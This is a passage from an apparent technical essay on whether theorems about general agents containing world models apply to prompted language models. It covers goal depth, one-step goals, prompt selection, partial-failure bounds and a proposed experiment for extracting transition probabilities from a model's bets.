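The theorem assumes that an agent is competent across a broad range of goals in the same environment. Richens and colleagues also call these goals "tasks", so leading language models' success at thousands of different prompted tasks can look like this kind of competence. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for instance, applies the theorem to agents that generalise across a "sufficiently broad range of tasks".

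### What changes from one task to the next

A benchmark task has at least four parts: an environment, a starting state, a goal, and a scoring rule that decides whether the agent succeeded. The scoring rule is separate from the goal because it can be wrong, as when a buggy program passes every test. Zhu makes a similar distinction between environment and task, and defines the aim of a generalist agent as a high average reward across both. The theorem instead fixes the environment and requires one policy to do well as the goal varies.

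| Suite | Environment | Starting state | Goal | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | None outside the text | New question | Always a correct answer | New answer key |
| Coding tasks | Usually a new repository | New code | New bug or feature | New tests |
| Web navigation | A few websites, shared by many tasks | Often the same page | New request | New check |
| Grid world with many goals | One grid | The same square | New target or sequence | The same rule throughout |

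Only the last row matches the theorem. Web navigation comes closest among ordinary benchmarks, since many requests concern the same website. Even published grid worlds often don't match it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the main test used 300 grids with one goal each. Swapping the start and the goal gave each grid a second goal but also changed the starting state.

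Five hundred goals in one environment are much more useful for extraction than five hundred environments with one goal each. Extraction needs several goals about the same transition because it works by finding the point at which an agent switches between two bets. If a suite contains only one such bet, on more than five successes in ten trials, and an optimal agent takes it, the observer learns only that the probability of success, p, is at least about 0.55.

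The definitions allow us to treat all these tasks as taking place in a single environment, the world, with each repository as a different starting state. Even then, each part of the world comes with only one or two goals, so there are too few choices to compare.

### Goals that a single action decides

Richens and colleagues separately prove Theorem 2, which covers agents that care only about the next step. Their "myopic" goals require the environment to be in one of a chosen set of states immediately after the agent's first action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability.

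Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and its goal is for a lamp to be on at the next step. If it presses the left button, an observer learns that the left is at least as likely to work as the right, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.02 and 0.01. To prove the general result, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any policy is compatible with any value of the probability.

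The proof uses ties, but the result doesn't depend on them. For any set of transition probabilities, shrinking all the differences between actions by the same factor leaves the best action for each one-step goal the same, while the probabilities themselves can be almost anything.

Deeper goals avoid this problem because both options can depend on the same transition. In the betting example, both bets are about taking action a in state s, so the observer compares two functions of a single unknown, p. With one-step goals, pressing left and pressing right test different transitions.

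Question answering is a one-step task in which the question is the state, the answer is the action, and marking ends the episode. Even a perfect score on a million such questions would be no evidence of a world model under the argument that infers one from success.

The model may still know a great deal. A correct answer to a question about how often payments time out is direct evidence that it knows. Theorem 2 applies to an observer who has only the policy, and an observer with extra information can also learn from one-step choices. For example, if an optimal model bets on heads and the observer knows that both available bets concern the same coin, the observer can infer that the model thinks heads at least as likely as tails.

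### When a long answer counts as depth

Goal depth can be small even when the agent writes thousands of words or takes hundreds of actions.

A 200-line proof could count as a deep goal because it may require 200 correct steps in order. But when a model only writes text, each action adds to the text with no uncertainty about the result, which *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls a deterministic append. Extraction would therefore have no unknown probabilities to recover and would reveal nothing about the subject of the proof.

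Agents that run commands can affect something outside the text, and they now complete very long tasks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a common measure called the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a system completes about half the time. On a suite of software tasks, the time horizon had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. But the goal of a sixteen-hour programming task may only be that all the tests eventually pass, which has a depth of 1. The agent can run the tests, find a mistake and try again as many times as it needs. A time limit makes this difficult in practice, but the theorem's goals have none. If every state is reachable, even an agent that edited the code at random would eventually succeed.

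A chain of actions has the kind of depth that extraction uses if the goal requires particular results in order, the agent only partly controls those results, and a bad result can't be undone. Suppose an agent has to move ten customers' accounts to a new system, with one attempt per account and no more than two failures. Each account adds an attempt and an outcome, so the goal has a depth of about 20. If the agent must also choose between two migration tools at the start, its choice depends on how reliable it expects each to be.

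The grid world with a key and a door meets only the requirement about order. Its moves are deterministic, and the agent can usually step back after a wrong one. The model's perfect record there is good evidence that it can handle sub-goals, but the only transition probabilities to recover are zeros and ones, which follow from the map and rules in the prompt. Goals with all three features are probably rare in benchmarks, because designers generally try to keep chance from affecting scores.

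### New goals and new environments

An older theorem seems better suited to agents that succeed in many environments. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well enough to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how strongly.

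In their setting, an agent makes a decision to maximise a known utility function. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value or hiding it from the agent, and the agent adopts a new policy. In the idealised case, the agent knows what changed. Its expected utility must stay within δ of the best possible under every change in a large set, including random mixtures of changes. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. If δ is small, the policies determine these approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to δ.

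Levine explains the method with a choice between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which works better. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it, while treatment B cures 30% of all patients. The observer sets the share of patients with the condition, α, and gradually raises it. An optimal agent switches from B to A when 0.9α + 0.1(1 − α) exceeds 0.3, which happens at α = 0.25. That switching point gives the observer one equation relating the agent's estimates of the cure rates, and other interventions provide more. The observer again looks for a switch, but changes the environment instead of the goal to find it.

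Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the pressure in a tank and the reading on its gauge always change together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can pursue any goal about them. But if someone jams the gauge, the agent also needs to know whether the reading depends on the pressure or the pressure on the reading, which it can't always infer from transition probabilities.

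Broad prompted competence looks more like adapting to new environments, since a coding agent works in one unfamiliar repository after another. But it doesn't meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem either. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables on which its utility depends, whereas a coding agent's job is to change the code. Moving to a different repository also changes the set of variables, which they point out is not naturally an intervention. They also leave out changes of objective, which they call task shifts, and list in-context learning as an example.

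Defenders of the inference from benchmarks can argue that success across hundreds of unfamiliar repositories is harder than what either theorem requires, and that an agent could hardly manage it without knowing how software behaves. This is quite plausible, but it is an ordinary inference from performance to knowledge and lacks the guarantee that makes the theorem attractive.

### The best prompt for each task

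There is a large difference between these two claims about a language model:

- For every goal in a set, there is a prompt or persona with which the model succeeds.
- There is one policy, fixed in advance, with which the model succeeds at every goal in the set.

The theorem requires the second claim. If researchers try several prompts on each task and report the best result, they have evidence only for the first.

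A model with no knowledge can do very well if researchers count a task as solved when any of several prompts works. Suppose the model chooses between two bets by tossing a coin, whatever the prompt. If researchers try five prompts on each task, the chance that at least one leads to the better bet is 97%. Counting a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds creates the same problem. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at every task will solve about 89% of the tasks within ten tries, but its failure rate on each task is still 0.8 if a perfect agent would always succeed.

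The first claim implies the second, because a rule that always uses the successful prompt for each goal turns the model into a single goal-conditioned policy. But someone had to look at the results to find each prompt, so the knowledge of the environment may be in the choice of prompts rather than in the model, as in the example of the program that counts letters.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing prompts with a rule that depends only on the goal, and fixing the rule before they score the model. They may use practice goals to find the best prompt, as long as they report results on new goals. The rule can assign different personas to different kinds of goal. Hu and colleagues found that expert personas improved writing and made coding worse, which would be a good reason to use them only for writing. But the rule is then part of the agent, so researchers who want to know what the language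 model contributes would have to test the model without the rule.

### Accurate models from agents that fail at some goals

A language model will nearly always fail completely on at least one goal in any large set, which makes the worst-case bound useless. The experiment by Richens and colleagues, described earlier, is still encouraging because extraction worked fairly well even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

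The experiments used average regret, the proportional shortfall averaged over the tested goals, instead of worst-case regret. As agents handled deeper goals at a given average regret, the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. The worst-case theorem gives the same rate.

This is possible because a modest mistake about p can cause near-total failure at a deep goal. Suppose p is 0.7 and the agent believes it is 0.6. The agent must bet on either 50 successes in a row or 20 failures in a row. Both are extremely unlikely, but the 50 successes are about 500 times more likely than the 20 failures. The agent's belief leads it to bet on the failures, so its failure rate on this goal is 0.998. Yet an observer who varied the number of failures would find a switching point that corresponds to 0.6, which is off by only 0.1.

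Deeper goals also don't make up for knowledge the agent lacks. For agents trained on 500 steps of experience, the average error fell only from 0.171 with goals of depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. For those trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031.

These results help the case for language models because researchers could measure average regret, and a few hopeless goals would not rule out a useful estimate. The experiment does not show whether a language model's failures would be as harmless to that estimate. Even the test agents' losing bets followed from their beliefs, whereas a language model may lose because it misread the goal or chose by the order of the options. If it refuses, it makes no bet. The average also covers only the goals used in the extraction procedure, so a high average score on other benchmarks cannot replace it.

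Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, whose co-authors include Richens, prove a theorem that allows for some failures. Their agent may fall short of the best achievable chance of success by more than ζ on a goal of depth n, but only with probability at most f. The recovered probabilities cover the actions that work reliably for the agent, and their error satisfies

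P(error ≥ φ + ε) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

for any ε > 0, where φ = ½√((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(f(1 − f)).

For example, with n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and f = 0.1, the error exceeds about 0.16 with a probability of at most 1.5%. If the agent breaks the bound on 30% of goals instead of 10%, the formula's upper limit on that probability is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. At depth 1,000, the guarantee would be strong again.

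The theorem assumes that failure at one goal is independent of failure at any other, which is implausible for a language model. The goals in a threshold test differ by a single number, so a model that misreads the prompt for k = 7 will probably misread the prompt for k = 8 in the same way. The tasks in the proof are also temporal-logic formulas, although the paper's abstract describes the agent's aims as language-conditioned. Applying the theorem to a prompted model therefore still requires connecting each prompt to a formula.

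### Studies that come close to extraction

No published study appears to have recovered transition probabilities from a language model's choices between goals. The closest studies either elicit predictions from models directly or compare models' stated beliefs with simple decisions.

Khetarpal and colleagues asked a language model to predict the next state in a task where a simulated robot had to move blocks close together. A search program then used these predictions to plan. With three blocks, the program never found a rewarding state within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action. When the language model first narrowed the choice to feasible actions, the program needed 2.75 simulations on average. This suggests that the model's predictions are more useful when it makes fewer of them, though the averages come from only four runs. *From Word to World* (2025) also examines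 whether language models can serve as world models from which other agents learn.

A model's choices can be inconsistent with its predictions, however. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) compared the two in medical diagnosis by asking a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asking it to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability captures all of the model's relevant information, the action should add no information about whether the patient has the condition. The action should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires knowing the model's utility function.

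Across four medical settings, the models' actions contained information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This is a good reason to try extracting probabilities from choices, which may reveal knowledge that a direct question misses. The small discrepancy also suggests that the strongest models' choices might be consistent enough for extraction to work. But these were one-step decisions, and the researchers used them to check stated probabilities, not to recover probabilities from choices alone.

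### A direct test

A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. The designer would generate one small environment, with perhaps six states and two actions, and choose its transition probabilities at random so that the model couldn't know them from pretraining. The prompt would contain a log of about 1,200 random steps, or roughly 100 for each state-action pair. It would not state the probabilities, because extraction might then just return a number the model had copied from the prompt.

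Each query would start a new conversation with the same system prompt, persona and log. The model would receive an either-or goal, such as "open with a and get at most k successes in 20 trials, or open with b and get more than k". The designer would use every k from 0 to 20, in five wordings, with the options in both orders, and repeat each version 20 times. That makes 4,200 queries per transition, each requiring one action. The value of k at which the model switches between a and b would narrow p to a range about 0.05 wide.

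It isn't yet clear how many runs are needed to estimate the action probabilities that Cifuentes's method requires. Levine lists a closely related question about the 2024 theorem as an open problem for mathematicians. The designer could also check whether Cifuentes's shorter goals, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures, give the same answer as the longer ones.

Several comparisons would help to interpret the results:

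- **True probabilities and log frequencies.** If p is 0.7 but the log happens to show 65 successes in 100, a model that learns from the log should switch near 0.65.
- **Wordings and option orders.** The switching point should stay the same across all ten versions of a goal.
- **A changed environment.** If the designer sets p to 0.4 and produces a new log, the switch should move from about k = 14 to k = 8.
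- **No log.** Without any experience to learn from, the model's bets should no longer follow p. If they do, the prompt is giving the answer away.
- **Stated probabilities.** In a separate conversation, the designer would ask the model for p, as Yamin and colleagues did with diagnoses.

In some runs, the model should also pursue the goal to the end. The designer knows p and can calculate the best achievable chance of success, so these runs would measure average regret directly. They would also detect a model that places good bets but then stops returning to state s.

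A leading model would probably pass this version, especially if it could run code, because it could count successes in the log and calculate the median. Passing would be real evidence that the prompt works as a goal input in this environment, since the bets would have to follow the stated goal across thousands of queries. But it would be little evidence about whether a model doing ordinary work gains knowledge of its environment that shows in its choices.

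In a harder version, the model could do a long session of ordinary work in a simulated booking system where some commands fail at hidden rates. The designer would copy the complete transcript into each new conversation and only then introduce the bets. To do well, the model would have to use failure rates that nobody had told it to track.
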